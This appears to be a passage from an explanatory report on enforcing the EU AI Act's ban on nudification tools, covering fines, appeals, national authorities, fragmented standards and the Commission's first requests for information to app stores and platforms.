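Article 75c allows the AI Office to impose penalties under Article 99(3), which sets the 7% ceiling for prohibited practices, but it also applies the lower ceiling of €15 million or 3% to breaches of "any applicable provision". The company with a turnover of €2 billion would probably argue that its maximum fine is therefore €60 million, not €140 million. This argument is weak, because the article on the lower ceiling expressly leaves out Article 5, and the Commission refers to 7%.

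These figures are only ceilings. To set the actual amount, an authority considers all relevant circumstances, including:

- how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much harm they suffered;
- whether the company acted intentionally or negligently;
- what technical and organisational measures it had taken;
- how the authority found out, and in particular whether the company reported the breach itself;
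- how well the company cooperated and what it did to reduce the harm to victims;
- its size, turnover and market share;
- any money it gained or saved through the breach;
- fines it has already received for the same conduct, including under other laws.

Safeguards therefore help determine whether a provider broke the ban, and if it did, a serious but unsuccessful effort can still reduce the fine. A provider that blocked most requests and fixed a loophole within a day should pay far less than one that sold undressing as a premium feature. National authorities can issue warnings instead of fines where national law provides for this.

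### Appeals and the Court of Justice

A company that the AI Office has fined can challenge the decision directly in the EU's General Court. The court has unlimited power to review the fine, so it can cancel, reduce or increase it. Its ruling can be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law.

The small photo editor would appeal to a court in its own country instead. If the outcome depends on what "reasonable and adequate" means, that court can suspend the case and ask the Court of Justice to interpret the phrase. A court whose decisions can't be appealed normally has to ask, unless the answer is already clear. The national court would then apply the interpretation to the editor's filters. This usually adds well over a year to the national proceedings.

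### Going directly to a national court

The European Commission says that victims and organisations can enforce the bans directly in court. A judge might therefore rule on a provider's safeguards before any regulator does.

This route is probably most useful for getting an urgent order to stop. The Dutch foundation Offlimits used a fast-track procedure against xAI before the ban applied. Compensation is harder to get because the AI Act has no rule on damages, so claimants must rely on other laws. They also usually have to prove their case without an authority's power to demand documents. A prompt that produces a forbidden image every time would be good evidence, but it may be hard to show how often a filter fails across millions of requests.

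The AI Act is also on the list of EU laws that approved organisations can enforce through representative actions, in which one organisation sues on behalf of many consumers. These actions may not help a woman shown in a fake nude, because a court could find that she is not a consumer of the generator if she never used it.

### Are the authorities ready?

Many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for choosing their authorities. On 17 June 2026, the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026) listed the position as clear in nine member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. The count also covers the bodies that oversee certifiers of high-risk systems, so some of the 12 may already have had the authority that matters here.

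In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium plans to give its telecoms regulator, BIPT, the central role and has set aside money for it, but its parliament still has to approve the law and has not set a date for the vote. Digital Minister Vanessa Matz, who supported the ban in talks between governments, blames the delay on the extra legal work of appointing several authorities.

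Bos (2026) reports in *Uitkleedapps verboden in de EU, maar handhaving hapert* that the three countries still had no supervisor two days after the ban began to apply. The Netherlands has chosen its data protection authority as supervisor, but the authority still lacks full powers because the Dutch parliament has not yet passed the necessary law.

The ban still applies in all these countries, and the AI Office can act against the largest generators there. The gap mainly helps smaller editors and nudifier sites. If a Belgian teenager complains about such a site, no Belgian authority clearly has the power to order it to stop. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to appoint an authority, but that could take years.

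The AI Office also has limited staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, and that unit's work goes far beyond nude images. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The AI Office can make a company that breaks the rules repay the full cost of supervising it, but it first needs enough staff to build the case.

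### Could 27 countries apply different standards?

National authorities could easily disagree about what is adequate, partly because they come from different fields. In an April 2026 version of the European Commission's list of national contact points, Latvia's was a consumer protection body, Italy's a cybersecurity agency and Luxembourg's a data protection commission. One authority might focus on how the product works for ordinary users, and another on how it withstands attacks. The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, warns of fragmentation, though the 2,000 figure presumably includes many specialised product regulators that will never examine an image generator.

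The AI Office's exclusive powers remove much of this risk for the largest generators. For other systems, the AI Act has a procedure for applying one country's decision across the EU. Suppose Latvia restricts a photo editor because its filter is too weak and notifies the other countries and the Commission. If nobody objects within 30 days, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take suitable action. If another authority objects, the Commission decides within 60 days of the notification. It can extend the restriction to the whole EU or make Latvia lift it.

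A strict reading can therefore spread across the EU if nobody objects in time. A lenient reading is harder to correct, because if Latvia examines the editor and decides that its filter is good enough, Latvia has no measure to notify and the procedure never starts. Another country can still restrict the editor on its own market, but it would have to do its own investigation.

National authorities also meet in the European AI Board, where they can compare cases and coordinate their work. The Commission's guidelines should make their interpretations of the standard more consistent once they are final.

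### The first enforcement steps

On the day the ban began to apply, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

The Commission made these requests under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create. The Commission is therefore asking how the four services help people find nudification apps, not whether any particular app has adequate safeguards. A request can lead to a formal investigation and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but it is not itself a finding of wrongdoing.

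This approach could have a quick effect because an app store can cut off many apps with one decision, even if nobody knows who owns them. But people who know a nudifier site's address can still visit it, and the requests will not clarify what "reasonable and adequate" means.

No authority appears to have announced a case under the AI Act's nudification ban by 4 December, though the AI Office had already begun to enforce other parts of the Act. On 1 September, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.
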